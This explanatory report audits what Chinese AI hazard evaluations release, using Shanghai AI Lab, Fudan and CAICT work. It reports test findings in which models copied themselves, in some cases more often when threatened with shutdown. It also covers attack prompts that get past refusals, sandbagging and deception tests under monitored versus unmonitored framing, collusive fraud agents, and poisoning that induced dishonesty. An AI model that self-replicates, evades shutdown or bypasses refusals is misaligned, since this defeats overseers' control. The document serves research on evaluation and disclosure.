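# What Chinese AI hazard evaluations disclose, and what they withhold

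## What a hazard evaluation produces and who publishes them in China

A hazard evaluation tests whether an AI model can help cause serious harm, or cause it by itself. Evaluators check whether the model is skilled at cyberattacks, has knowledge that would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, can copy itself onto another computer, or deceives the people who run it. In China, as elsewhere, universities, government bodies, companies and non-profit groups carry out these tests. Each test produces a collection of files, and the evaluators must decide which to publish online. This is hard because the files that would let another scientist check the work are often the ones that would help someone do harm.

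### From question to score

Suppose a university group wants to know whether chatbots can help people steal biscuits. The staff-room tin has a lock with three number wheels, and the group worries that someone who knows nothing about locks could open it with a chatbot's help.

Two members of the group who understand locks begin by writing 100 questions, each with four possible answers, and a third member removes any that are ambiguous. One question is how many combinations three ten-digit wheels allow (1,000). The group keeps the correct answers in a separate file, the answer key. A model that guessed at random would get about 25 right, so only a score well above that is evidence that the model knows about locks.

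Knowing about locks is different from opening one, so the group also builds a simulated tin. A program called the agent code shows the model the state of the lock, carries out the moves the model chooses, and stops after 200 combinations. Many models refuse to help with theft, and a refusal hides whatever the model knows. The group therefore writes attack prompts, which are rewordings meant to get past a refusal, for example by claiming that the user owns the tin.

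The group then runs everything on a model and saves each exchange word for word in transcripts. A marker, either a person or a second AI model, compares the transcripts with the key and works out the scores. For example, the model might get 80 of the 100 questions right. It might refuse 90 of 100 plain requests for help, but only 40 of them once the group adds the attack prompts. It might open the simulated tin in 3 of 10 runs.

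The 30% success rate is close to worthless, though it sounds worrying, because luck could easily produce it. Anyone who tries 200 different combinations out of 1,000 will open the lock by chance one time in five, and ten such runs will yield three or more successes about a third of the time. Readers can't see this from the success rate without the agent code or a paper that states the limit of 200.

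Half a year later, a new model gets 90 questions right. It may be better at locks, or its developer may have collected the questions from the web as training data. The latter is called contamination, and it inflates scores. Evaluators guard against it with a held-out set of questions that they never publish. Suppose the group had kept 30 of its 100 questions private, and the old model got 56 of the 70 public questions and 24 of the 30 private ones, while the new model gets 68 and 22. The new model then improved only on the questions that could have been in its training data.

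### What an outsider can do with each file

The biscuit test leaves six artefacts, an artefact being any separate product of an evaluation. Their uses differ a good deal.

| Artefact | Check the result | Repeat the test | Train a model on it | Misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Judge whether they bear on the danger | Yes, after working out the answers | Yes, which inflates later scores | Somewhat: they show which steps matter |
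| Answer key | Find errors in the marking | Yes, with the questions | Yes, and contamination is at its worst | Seriously, if the answers are hard to find elsewhere |
| Agent code | See what tools and limits the model had | Yes, on other models | Yes, as a practice ground | Yes, by pointing it at a real target |
| Attack prompts | See how hard the testers pushed | Yes, until developers change the model | Yes, to teach a model to refuse | Yes, by pasting them into a chatbot |
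| Transcripts | Mark every answer again | Only as a record to compare with a new run | Yes, a model can imitate successful runs | Seriously: a successful run contains the method |
| Scores | Check the arithmetic and little else | No | No | Barely, though they show which model is most capable |

The seriousness of the risk in the last column depends on the subject. An answer key made of textbook chemistry facts endangers nobody, but one that gathers scattered expert knowledge about pathogens could. Checking an evaluation also doesn't always require the dangerous file. For example, the group could print the limit of 200 attempts in its paper and withhold the agent code.

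In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He observed that people easily overlook these hazards because they are subtler than physical threats. The term covers only true information, so an answer key full of mistakes is not an information hazard.

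*Types of information hazards*, a summary of Bostrom's categories, lists several ways information can do harm, and three of them bear directly on evaluations. A data hazard is specific information that can do harm, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea that can do harm even without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent idea or piece of data. Answer keys and transcripts are mostly data hazards. A paper that describes a new way of getting past a model's refusals can still be an idea hazard with every prompt removed. Even a score alone can be an attention hazard if it shows that a freely downloadable model does unusually well on a dangerous task.

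Between publishing everything and publishing nothing there are three intermediate grades:

- Full release: anyone can download the artefact without asking.
- Partial release: a sample or a filtered version is public, and the makers hold back the rest.
- Gated access: the artefact goes only to applicants whose identity or purpose the makers have checked.
- Results-only publication: scores or findings are public, but the test that produced them is not.
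- No release: outsiders get nothing, and may not know that the test took place.

One evaluation can fall under several grades at once, with its questions fully released, its transcripts restricted and its attack prompts unpublished. A download form that admits everyone who fills it in is effectively full release. The last grade is hard to count because unpublished tests leave no trace, so any tally of what a country's evaluators withhold will be too low.

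### The Chinese publishers

Several kinds of institution in China test AI models for danger, and most of them answer to some level of government.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have tested models for self-replication. Fudan and Tsinghua University in Beijing are both public universities under the Ministry of Education, and their presidents, like those of other Chinese universities, are generally Communist Party officials. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) connects this with research priorities that align with national goals. Tsinghua's AI safety work extends beyond testing models. The computer scientist and Turing Award winner Andrew Yao leads its College of AI, and Xue Lan's Institute for AI International Governance does policy research.

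The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that dates from 2020, both develops and tests AI. Shanghai's municipal government funds it, and the national government may too, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024), a survey of Chinese bodies that do work like that of the British and American AI safety institutes. The laboratory's OpenCompass platform, whose code has been on GitHub since July 2023, ranks Chinese and foreign models on existing tests. Elmgren and Guest counted six safety tests on the platform in 2024. The five whose content they could establish covered toxic comments, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to adversarial attacks, so none of these was a hazard evaluation in the sense above. The laboratory's own work does include questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

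Chinese institutions use "safety" to cover offensive or politically unwelcome output as well as catastrophic misuse, so a long list of published safety tests may contain few hazard evaluations.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, is the closest of these bodies to an official tester. It has evaluated AI products for outside parties since 2018. Its Fangsheng platform covers gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality". It also covers "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations" in a model's output, which Elmgren and Guest read as a possible sign of concern about loss of control. Companies sign up voluntarily and have a commercial reason to do so, since a good score helps them sell. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reported that CAICT invited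 firms to register for its 2026 round.

Beijing also has the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI). Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, directs it, and the city's Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology supervises it. A profile on the website of Beijing Normal University's Liu Chao Lab lists CAICT, Tsinghua, Peking University and several companies among the institute's research partners. On a Hugging Face page, Beijing-AISI describes its field as the monitoring and evaluation of AI risks, safeguards and ethics. Singer and colleagues wrote in 2025 only that it "appears to carry out" relevant evaluations of Chinese models.

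The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network launched in Paris in February 2025. Its members include Tsinghua, CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, another state-backed institute with its own testing platform. Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA mainly represents China in international discussions and, as of June 2025, did not itself test models. Outsiders easily mistake it for a testing body because its representatives have presented it abroad as China's version of an AI safety institute. Its leaders say it has government support, which Singer and colleagues find credible, but its exact tie to the government is unclear. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. The British institute does test models, so its releases are better compared with those of CAICT and the two city-backed institutes than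 with CnAISDA's.

Concordia AI, in Beijing, belongs to no ministry or university. It tests models through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which it describes as independent. According to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, it launched the platform's second version on 19 July 2026. In March 2024 it joined CAICT, one of the official bodies, in asking for examples of good practice in managing the risks of advanced AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Kwan Yee Ng, a Concordia staff member, among its contributors.

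The official testers also help write the rules. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the AI safety group of TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards. One vice-chair comes from CAICT and another from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, Zhou suggested that countries might recognise one another's evaluation results. Mutual recognition would be hard to arrange for tests that outsiders cannot inspect.

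### Where the files go, and who can reach them

AI researchers, including Chinese ones, release much of their work through three American websites. arXiv holds papers, usually before peer review, and GitHub holds code. Hugging Face holds trained models and datasets, so it is a suitable place to publish a set of test questions. China's internet filter, the Great Firewall, treats the three sites differently.

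arXiv is mostly open. GreatFire, a group that tests websites from inside mainland China, gives it a mixed verdict that sounds worse than it is. Of 24 arXiv addresses in its records up to August 2026, the firewall blocked 11 and disrupted 7 some of the time. But 10 of the 11 were old-style unencrypted links. The encrypted front page loads, as do all three encrypted abstract pages on the list, while two encrypted PDF files load only intermittently. A researcher in Shanghai with a modern browser can therefore usually read a new paper, perhaps after a second try. Copies closer to home are scarce. arXiv decided in 2024 to shut its official mirror sites, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2025) recounted. An outside project, cenXiv, offers a Chinese and English interface to arXiv at a Chinese address but is still in trial operation.

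GitHub is unreliable in China. In late August 2026 GreatFire reported interference in one of its last two conclusive tests of a GitHub page. By 26 November the figure for a second page was one in three, but that page belongs to GreatFire and may be treated differently because the group campaigns against censorship. So few tests can rule out a complete block but show little else. The main domestic alternative is Gitee, which has more than 14 million developers and 40 million code repositories by its owner's count, according to TMTPost's *英伟达129亿美元买下Hugging Face* (2026).

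Beijing-AISI's profile is on a Hugging Face demonstration page, which readers in China may be unable to open directly. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) describes Hugging Face as by far the largest site of its kind, with more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets. The post announces a deal to buy it for about $12.9 billion and promises to keep it open to all. China blocked the site in 2023. A spokesperson told Matsakis (2023), in *Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms 'regrettable accessibility issues' in China*, that "there's not much we can do against government regulations for now". Researchers could then reach it only through a virtual private network, which carries traffic around the firewall, according to *Hugging Face Blocked!* (L-Squared). There is no sign that the block has eased. In an undated forum thread, *Hf.space has been blocked in China*, users reported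 that the firewall had begun to stop the site's demonstration pages as well, though this is weak evidence.

Software makers have adapted by supporting ModelScope, Alibaba's counterpart to Hugging Face. Xinference, a program for running AI models, switches to ModelScope when it detects a computer set to Simplified Chinese, according to its manual, *Download Sources*. MindNLP's *Use mirror to download models and datasets* also offers ModelScope as an option. CNCF (2026), a foundation for cloud software, gave rough counts of over 10,000 models on ModelScope and over a million on Hugging Face. The company behind Gitee argued to TMTPost that the Nvidia deal makes dependence on one foreign platform riskier for China. The company has an interest in saying so because it is preparing to sell shares to the public.

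Users in China can get Hugging Face files that are not on ModelScope through HF-Mirror, an unofficial mirror site. It works for full releases but much less well for gated ones. HF-Mirror does not support logins, to protect users' accounts, so a researcher who wants a gated dataset must first apply and get an access token on the official Hugging Face site, which China's firewall blocks, before using the mirror. A Chinese group that gates its questions on Hugging Face therefore makes them harder to get for researchers in China than for those abroad, whether or not it intends to.

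## Checking what Chinese research groups have released

A paper on a hazard evaluation often describes more files than its authors put online. To find out what is missing, an auditor lists everything the test must have used, then looks for each item in the paper and in its repository, the online folder that holds the paper's files.

### How to audit a publication

The list for the biscuit test consists of its six artefacts. The auditor checks the paper for data and code statements, which give the files' location, and for an ethics statement, where authors can explain what they withheld and why. Some authors omit all three and put a link on the first page instead, so a missing statement is not evidence of secrecy.

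The auditor then opens the repository and counts the questions. If the biscuit paper reports 100 and the repository holds 70, the release is partial. This check is needed even if another website labels the code "available", because the repository might contain only a scoring script.

The licence also matters because it gives others legal permission to copy and reuse the files. Without one, copyright still applies, so a careful university may refuse to use files that anyone can download. GitHub keeps a dated history of changes, so an auditor can see whether the research group posted the files along with the paper, added them a year later or took some down.

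Many evaluations reuse tests that others have already published. A group that runs someone else's public questions did not decide to release them, so the auditor has to separate borrowed tests from the group's own. Otherwise, a Chinese report that uses five American question sets would be counted as five Chinese releases.

"Withheld" applies only when authors explain that they held a file back. If they never mention the file and a search doesn't find it, the result is "none found", because they may have withheld it, forgotten it or posted it somewhere obscure.

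### Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk reports

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers seven risk areas and 18 models from Chinese and Western developers. The lab sorted models into green (routine use), yellow (stronger safeguards needed) and red (development or deployment should stop) zones, and put none in the red zone. Testing ended on 10 July 2025, so the scores are no guide to current models, but the report is still good evidence of what the lab chooses to publish.

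The report has no section on code or data. Its "Ethics and Safety" paragraph sets out the principle that safety should advance in step with capability, but doesn't mention which files are public. An auditor therefore has to check the risk areas one at a time.

To test cyberattack ability, the lab used several borrowed tests and one of its own. The borrowed tests are four sets of knowledge questions and CyBench, a collection of 40 professional hacking puzzles. In each puzzle, the model must get into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text called a flag. DeepSeek-R1 did best, solving 10 of the 40.

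The lab's own test, PACEbench, had 15 scenarios in July 2025. Nine involved a single known software flaw, three involved a network of several machines, one involved a chain of linked attacks, and two involved a firewall. The nine single-flaw scenarios ran on iChunqiu, a Chinese website with practice targets, where between 28% and 86% of human users had succeeded. The lab dated these rates unusually precisely, to 19:30 on 3 July. It ran the other scenarios on isolated machines, some of them using Vulhub, a public collection of deliberately vulnerable software. Most of the components were therefore already public, and the lab contributed their arrangement and the agent that attacks them.

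Shanghai AI Lab published the instructions for this agent but replaced several passages, including the one on attack methods, with the word "Omit", and gave no reason. The lab may have been cautious, but it also used "Omit" in a prompt for models to grade their own answers, where there is little to hide, so it may only have been saving space.

*PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, October 2025), a paper devoted to the test, describes 32 environments: 17 single-flaw tasks, seven mixed networks, five chains and three firewalls. The main text names a project website but has no data or ethics statement. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, has a page for the paper, and an entry on the summary site Paper Notes marks the code as available on GitHub. The account name matches the first author's university email address, so the repository is probably genuine. The entry gives no licence and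 doesn't show whether the repository contains all 32 environments. A full release is likely, but an auditor shouldn't accept the entry's label without checking.

A PACEbench score cited without a date could be off by a factor of two or more. Six models took both the July and October versions, and all six scored lower in October. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 0.417 to 0.241 and DeepSeek-R1 from 0.133 to zero. The scores fell because the lab had changed the tasks and their weights, cut the number of steps allowed on single-flaw tasks from 150 to 80, and dropped a badly configured firewall that a few models had passed in July.

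Some errors are visible from the published scores alone. The October paper weights the four parts of the test at 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%. GPT-5-mini's subscores of 0.353, 0.263, 0.316 and zero then give a total of 0.244, but the paper reports 0.185. Either a subscore or the total is wrong. A total of 0.244 would put GPT-5-mini narrowly ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the paper's top-ranked model. The July report is also inconsistent. Its results table lists CyBench scores of 10% for DeepSeek-V3 and 25% for DeepSeek-R1, but its conclusion lists 25% and 7.5%. Transcripts would resolve these discrepancies, but neither publication includes a full set.

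Shanghai AI Lab wrote no biology or chemistry tests of its own. Concordia AI ran this part, using public question sets on laboratory work, toxicity and hazardous knowledge. One was WMDP, whose makers removed the most sensitive material before release. The lab listed as a limitation that it had no access to more hazardous private datasets, such as the Virology Capabilities Test. It could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone.

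The lab did publish the biology and chemistry scores for each model. The report names several freely downloadable models that refused fewer than one in twenty requests on one set of explicitly dangerous chemistry questions. Developers need that information, but it is also an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, because it shows malicious readers which models to try. The lab evidently either thought the warning was worth the risk or didn't see a risk, and the report doesn't discuss the choice.

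The persuasion test is mostly original. The lab recruited 8,913 people, and each discussed three randomly assigned topics with a chatbot that was secretly trying to change their opinion. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded most often, in 63.1% of conversations. The report lists all nine topics, including self-driving cars, nuclear energy and a ban on disposable plastic. It doesn't include the conversations, which should number about 26,700. Privacy would be a good reason to withhold them, but the report doesn't give a reason. Its passage on the participants covers their age, gender, region and education but doesn't mention consent or ethical review. The text mentions ten models, but the results table has nine. In a companion test, one AI model tried to persuade another, partly on ballot measures the lab took from a public OpenAI collection.

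The lab relied on other people's work to test models for deception. It ran MASK, a public test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. It also tested how readily models would underperform on request, by asking them to aim for a particular low score on 200 questions from MMLU, a well-known general knowledge test. The lab added a scoring formula and published it. It didn't identify the 200 questions, so another group could repeat the method but not the exact test.

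To evaluate what it calls "uncontrolled AI R&D", the lab told models either that it was monitoring them or that it was not, and compared how often attack prompts worked in the two conditions. Most of the prompts came from SALAD-Bench, an earlier dataset whose authors include Jing Shao, one of the report's two technical leads. The text about monitoring is new, and the report prints one version in full and another with gaps.

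### Self-replication and collusion

The lab's release decisions matter most for self-replication, because the test was new and its results are easy to misunderstand. In the test, the model runs as a service on a cluster of linked computers. The lab overloads the service, tells the model to restore it and points it to an operations manual. Starting more copies of itself is the obvious remedy, though the instruction doesn't ask for it. The lab counts the run as self-replication if the model starts at least one copy.

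A human administrator would do the same with an overloaded server, so this is much milder than a model escaping onto the internet. The closed models copied only the program that calls them, while the models themselves stayed on their developers' computers, a difference Shanghai AI Lab acknowledged. A more informative measure is how often a model made more copies than the task required. Qwen-2.5-72B did so in all ten of its runs and the Claude models in none.

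The report includes the task instruction and shortened command records from four of more than 200 runs, but not the operations manual. This is the same problem as the limit of 200 attempts in the biscuit test. If the manual explains how to start new copies, a high success rate mainly shows that the model can follow a manual. Publishing it probably wouldn't have endangered anyone, since running several copies of a service is routine work.

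Shanghai AI Lab did publish its trial count, ten runs per model, so readers can judge one of its more striking claims. When the lab told OpenAI's o4-mini not to use any cluster resources, the model copied itself in two of the ten runs. When the lab added that it would shut the model down and replace it if it failed, the model copied itself in three. Excessive copying also rose, from no runs to two. The lab took these increases as a sign that the model breaks rules more readily when its survival is at stake, but differences of one or two runs in ten could easily be due to chance.

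The lab tests the last area, collusion, in a simulated social network where ten malicious agents try to defraud 100 ordinary ones. It extended two existing simulators with private messages and wrote 140 opening posts, five for each of 28 kinds of fraud. Agents running on DeepSeek-R1 defrauded 41% of the population when they could cooperate and 17% when they could not. The report describes the set-up in detail and shows examples, but it doesn't include the full set of posts or a link to the extended simulator. The lab doesn't cite safety as a reason for withholding the posts, though it would be a plausible one, since convincing posts could be used in real scams.

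*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, version 1.5 (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), updates five of the seven areas. It leaves the biology and chemistry area unchanged, along with collusion. Testing of the 13 new models ended on 31 January 2026 and the report is dated 15 February, so any review after the last test took about two weeks at most. The report includes a change log, which makes it much easier to audit, but again has no section on code or data.

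The main change in the cyberattack section is that PACEbench grew from 15 scenarios to 32, but the October paper already had 32. The newer material includes a self-replication scenario in which the model faces repeated threats of termination, and a study of agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Liu and colleagues also found that 1% to 5% of bad examples in the training data was enough to make a model dishonest on unrelated subjects. Unlike the first version, this one also proposes defences, such as a contest between attacking and defending models that helps repair software flaws. Defensive methods are usually easier to publish than attacks, although a program that finds flaws to repair them could also help attackers.

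### Fudan's self-replication papers

Researchers at Fudan had tested self-replication more directly a few months earlier. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) built agents on two freely downloadable models, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B, and had them try to create a separate, running copy of themselves. The Llama agent succeeded in 50% of trials and the Qwen agent in 90%. These percentages could come from as few as ten trials, and five successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 20% and 80%. That uncertainty hardly affects the main finding, because one genuine success is enough to show that a model can replicate itself.

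Pan and colleagues also reported that the agents could copy themselves to avoid being shut down and could start a chain of copies. They called the work a "timely alert" and asked for international cooperation on governance. This amounts to an argument for publishing such findings so that others can prepare for the risk.

The follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), widened the test to 32 AI systems, of which 11 succeeded. The paper presents this as the first evaluation of the whole task from start to finish. Earlier evaluations had split replication into smaller tasks and had generally found that models lacked the planning and persistence for some of them. A different test with a different agent can give a different answer for similar models, so the Fudan result does not simply contradict the earlier ones.

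The agent code is therefore the most important and most sensitive artefact in both papers. Anyone can download the two models from the first study, so the agent is the main thing another laboratory would need to repeat the experiment, or a reckless person would need to try it outside a laboratory. The papers' findings and general design are public, but neither paper's headline claims show whether the complete agent is public too.

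### Three older datasets

Chinese groups published safety datasets before they turned to hazard evaluations. Three of those datasets are useful as history because the groups did not put everything online at once.

Tsinghua's SafetyBench, from 2023, has 11,435 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as offensive language, mental health and privacy. The group published the questions but at first withheld the answers to the main test set, and scored other people's results through an online leaderboard. Withholding the answers protects against contamination and has little to do with danger. The group also made a smaller Chinese set without highly sensitive keywords, because the filters on some Chinese chatbots would have blocked questions containing them. The smaller set made testing easier without hiding anything, since the complete set stayed public.

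Flames, by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan, also dates from 2023. It consists of 2,251 Chinese prompts designed to provoke unfair, immoral, illegal or unsafe answers, 1,000 of which are public. S-Eval, by Zhejiang University and Alibaba, followed in 2024 with 20,000 basic prompts and 200,000 attack prompts made from them. Its makers first released only a small part of the collection, out of caution, and said they had mixed just a few high-risk prompts with milder ones.

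### The results in one table

"Not established" in the last column means that the evidence is not enough to determine the grade. It does not mean that the authors withheld the files.

| Publication and area | Test material | Origin | What readers get | Grade of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Lab, cyber puzzles and knowledge | CyBench (40 tasks) and four question sets | Borrowed | Scores; the tests are public elsewhere | Not the lab's decision |
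| Liu and colleagues, PACEbench | 15 scenarios, later 32 | Own, from known flaws | Scores, agent instructions with gaps, a GitHub listing | Probably full; licence not established |
| Shanghai AI Lab, biology and chemistry | Public question sets | Borrowed | Scores for each model | Not the lab's decision |
| Shanghai AI Lab, persuasion | Nine topics, 8,913 people | Mostly own | Topics, scores, a shortened sample dialogue | Partial |
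| Shanghai AI Lab, deception | MASK and 200 MMLU questions | Borrowed, with a new formula | Formula and scores, but not the list of 200 | Partial |
| Shanghai AI Lab, uncontrolled AI R&D | Existing attack prompts, new text about monitoring | Mixed | Scores, one prompt in full, one with gaps | Partial |
| Shanghai AI Lab, self-replication | Server task, ten runs per model | Own | Instruction, scores, four shortened records | Partial |
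| Shanghai AI Lab, collusion | 140 scam posts, extended simulator | Own, on existing simulators | Scores and examples | Close to results-only |
| Liu and colleagues, version 1.5 | New tests in five areas | Mostly own | Scores and a change log | Not established |
| Pan and colleagues, self-replication | Two models | Own | Findings and general design | Not established |
| Fudan's 2025 follow-up | 32 AI systems | Own | Findings and general design | Not established |
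| SafetyBench | 11,435 questions | Own | All questions; main answers held back at first | Partial at launch |
| Flames | 2,251 prompts | Own | 1,000 prompts | Partial |
| S-Eval | 220,000 prompts | Own | A small part at first, with few high-risk prompts | Partial at launch |

### Two claims about Chinese practice

The sample is small and not random. Its hazard evaluations come from five publications by two Shanghai institutions. These publications were included because they are prominent and in English, which favours groups that like to publish. The three older datasets were included because they looked like partial releases, which biases the sample the other way. The table has no companies or official testers. It also lacks ForesightSafety Bench, the Beijing institute's test suite, so it can't show whether Beijing's practice differs from Shanghai's. Groups that published nothing could not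 be included.

The lab usually publishes every score, describes the method at length and prints a few samples, but it releases few files. PACEbench is the only hazard evaluation in the table that looks like a full release, and it consists largely of flaws that were public before the lab used them. The table therefore gives little support to the common claim that Chinese groups release hazard material in full by default. That claim may come partly from the borrowed tests. A reader who sees a Chinese report full of questions about pathogens and chemical weapons could easily assume that its authors wrote and released them.

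The table doesn't show a policy of withholding either. Of these groups, only S-Eval's makers clearly gave danger as a reason for withholding anything. Much of what is missing, such as the operations manual and the list of 200 questions, is harmless. Researchers everywhere leave out files because tidying them is tedious, and that explains these gaps at least as well as caution does.

The other claim is that Chinese groups withhold politically sensitive material and release physically dangerous material. A proper test would need a group that had both kinds and released only one, and the table has no such case. The biological and chemical questions in the Shanghai report came from other people, so the lab could not have withheld them. The material missing from the lab's own work includes attack instructions, scam posts and most of the self-replication records, none of which is political. S-Eval's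 stated reason for withholding material was the level of risk. The keyword filter in SafetyBench is the one clear trace of political sensitivity, and it removed nothing from the full public set.

Political caution could still have influenced the choice of topics. The nine persuasion topics include animal testing, gene editing and the use of AI in court, but nothing about the Communist Party, Taiwan or any Chinese leader. If researchers avoid politically sensitive subjects when they design these tests, an audit that compares a paper with its repository will find no sign of censorship, because the questions were never written.

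## Official testers and companies that publish results without the tests

The Shanghai AI Laboratory releases few files, but it publishes each model's name with its score. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, usually withholds the names as well, so readers learn how many models did badly but not which ones or what questions the test contained.

### CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark

CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 and recruits companies for it through the AI Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body. The newsletter ChinAI compared three Chinese safety evaluations in 2025 and rated CAICT's well ahead of the others for regular updates. The original benchmark covered the content a model produces, its resistance to attack prompts, and the safety of applications. But according to Concordia AI, the results CAICT published during 2025 covered only hallucinations (false statements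 that a model presents as fact) and the security of coding models.

Version 2.0 followed on 10 February 2026. It adds tests for particular industries such as energy and finance, tests of AI agents, and a "frontier" part on self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains. CAICT's first results of 2026 covered agents that run on a user's own device. The agents rarely produced harmful text, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The test categories that CAICT announced for the first half of the year cover only some of version 2.0, and Concordia AI found it unclear when the frontier tests would take place.

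CAICT scheduled that round for June and July, with certificates and published results to follow. The tests ChinAI highlighted from the announcement include the security of coding models, AI smartphones and platforms for developing large models, and how autonomously AI writes code. A company with a weak model has little reason to register. Anonymity probably makes such companies more willing to take part, which gives CAICT more data but leaves the public with less information.

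CAICT's safety report of November 2025 describes a Chinese reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers) whose rate of harmful output rose by 200% under attack. This tripling could mean a rise from 1% to 3% or from 30% to 90%. Because the report doesn't name the model, outsiders can't run it to find out the actual rates.

CAICT sometimes names the models it tests. In a joint test with Ant Group, a financial technology company, it named DeepSeek-R1 and found that 6% of the model's reasoning touched on "sensitive categories". The same report names R1 in connection with a flaw that Peking University researchers discovered, in which certain inputs make the model reason endlessly. R1 was famous and anyone could download it, so hiding its name would have protected little. The same is true of the 15 coding models that CAICT tested in 2025, yet ChinAI found that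 most of the reported results were anonymised.

There is no sign that CAICT has published any of its questions, from any round.

### The test of 15 coding models

CAICT ran this test in July 2025 on nine models from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model a "controllable" risk, three low, nine medium and two high. The full results came out on 24 November, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* gives the main figures.

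| What the models had to do | Result | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Write code from a description | Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts; 9.5% of outputs could do real harm unchanged | The requests, and the rule for what counts as working |
| Withstand advanced attack prompts | Refusals below 40% | The attack prompts |
| Rewrite code for a malicious purpose | Models resisted 53.7% of the time | The code they received |
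| Explain code in words | Some errors, with less potential for misuse | The code and the correct explanations |

The models are free to download, so another laboratory could write its own requests for attack code and count how often it got any. If it succeeded in 15% of attempts instead of CAICT's 32.7%, CAICT might have made easier requests or counted programs that don't really work. Nobody could tell which without CAICT's requests and marking rule. Publishing the marking rule would endanger no one, but CAICT has a good reason to withhold transcripts containing outputs that work unchanged, since those are finished attack tools.

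CAICT also did not publish the thresholds between its low, medium and high risk grades, though it could have done so without revealing any of the test requests. Without the thresholds, readers can't tell whether the nine medium-risk models were near the top or bottom of that band.

Even so, the anonymity is incomplete. Only four of the 15 models received one of the two milder grades, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must be medium or high risk. Readers can't draw a similar conclusion about DeepSeek or Zhipu, whose models could all be among the four. Anonymous grades therefore expose the company with the most models in the test, whether or not its models are worse than the others.

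### Where the findings go

CAICT is part of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, so it can inform that ministry without publishing anything. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that one CAICT report had four authors, who came from CAICT itself, the industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. They had read foreign work closely, including a German research centre's working paper on attack prompts. CAICT therefore benefits from other researchers' openness but isn't as open with its own tests.

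Companies also submit self-assessments to the government when they enter their systems in its algorithm registry. *AI Policy in China*, a talk from about 2024 on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, suggests that regulators who became worried about biological weapons could ask developers to add tests for that risk to their self-assessments. Such tests were not yet required. Concordia AI's newsletter reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control and biological risks, so the regulator now has more reason to ask for them.

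Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, leads one of the two main expert drafts of a national AI law. In an interview with the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which ChinAI summarised, she said China doesn't require regular red-teaming (testers attacking a model to find its weaknesses) for the most advanced models. Oversight of these models depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

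There is a reasonable case for such a system. A developer that finds its model can help with a pathogen can give the regulator all the details, including the transcripts, without revealing them to anyone who might misuse them. The regulator can then order a fix before the weakness becomes known. A government that relied on publication for such findings would learn of the danger at the same time as everyone else.

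But reporting works only if someone has looked for the danger. Without a duty to test regularly, a company can meet its obligations by finding nothing, and it also decides which findings are serious enough to report. Other developers don't learn about a weakness that their own models may share, and outsiders can't tell whether the regulator has received many alarming results or none. Zhang's account describes a channel between companies and the state, but gives no reason to expect public disclosure.

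The channel looks unfinished. Late in 2025 a Chinese standards body issued guidelines for AI emergencies, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found only a brief reference to frontier risks in them. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI that imposes no new legal requirements. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, of Tongji University's law school, argued in a paper that Concordia AI summarised in 2026 that China lacks adequate ways to assess open-source models or track their spread. They proposed a permanent centre where companies, safety experts and regulators would agree on common methods and standards for evaluating these models' risks. Their proposal suggests that no such body already exists in private.

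Some official findings do reach the public. When OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model act on a user's computer, became popular in China in early 2026, the industry ministry's vulnerability database warned that some versions carried high security risks. The national cybersecurity emergency team and the Ministry of State Security then issued their own warnings. CAICT, working with two universities, disclosed a flaw in the program and published a patch. The difference from the coding models may be that users could act on these warnings at once by updating or removing the program, whereas they can't patch a model that too readily writes malware.

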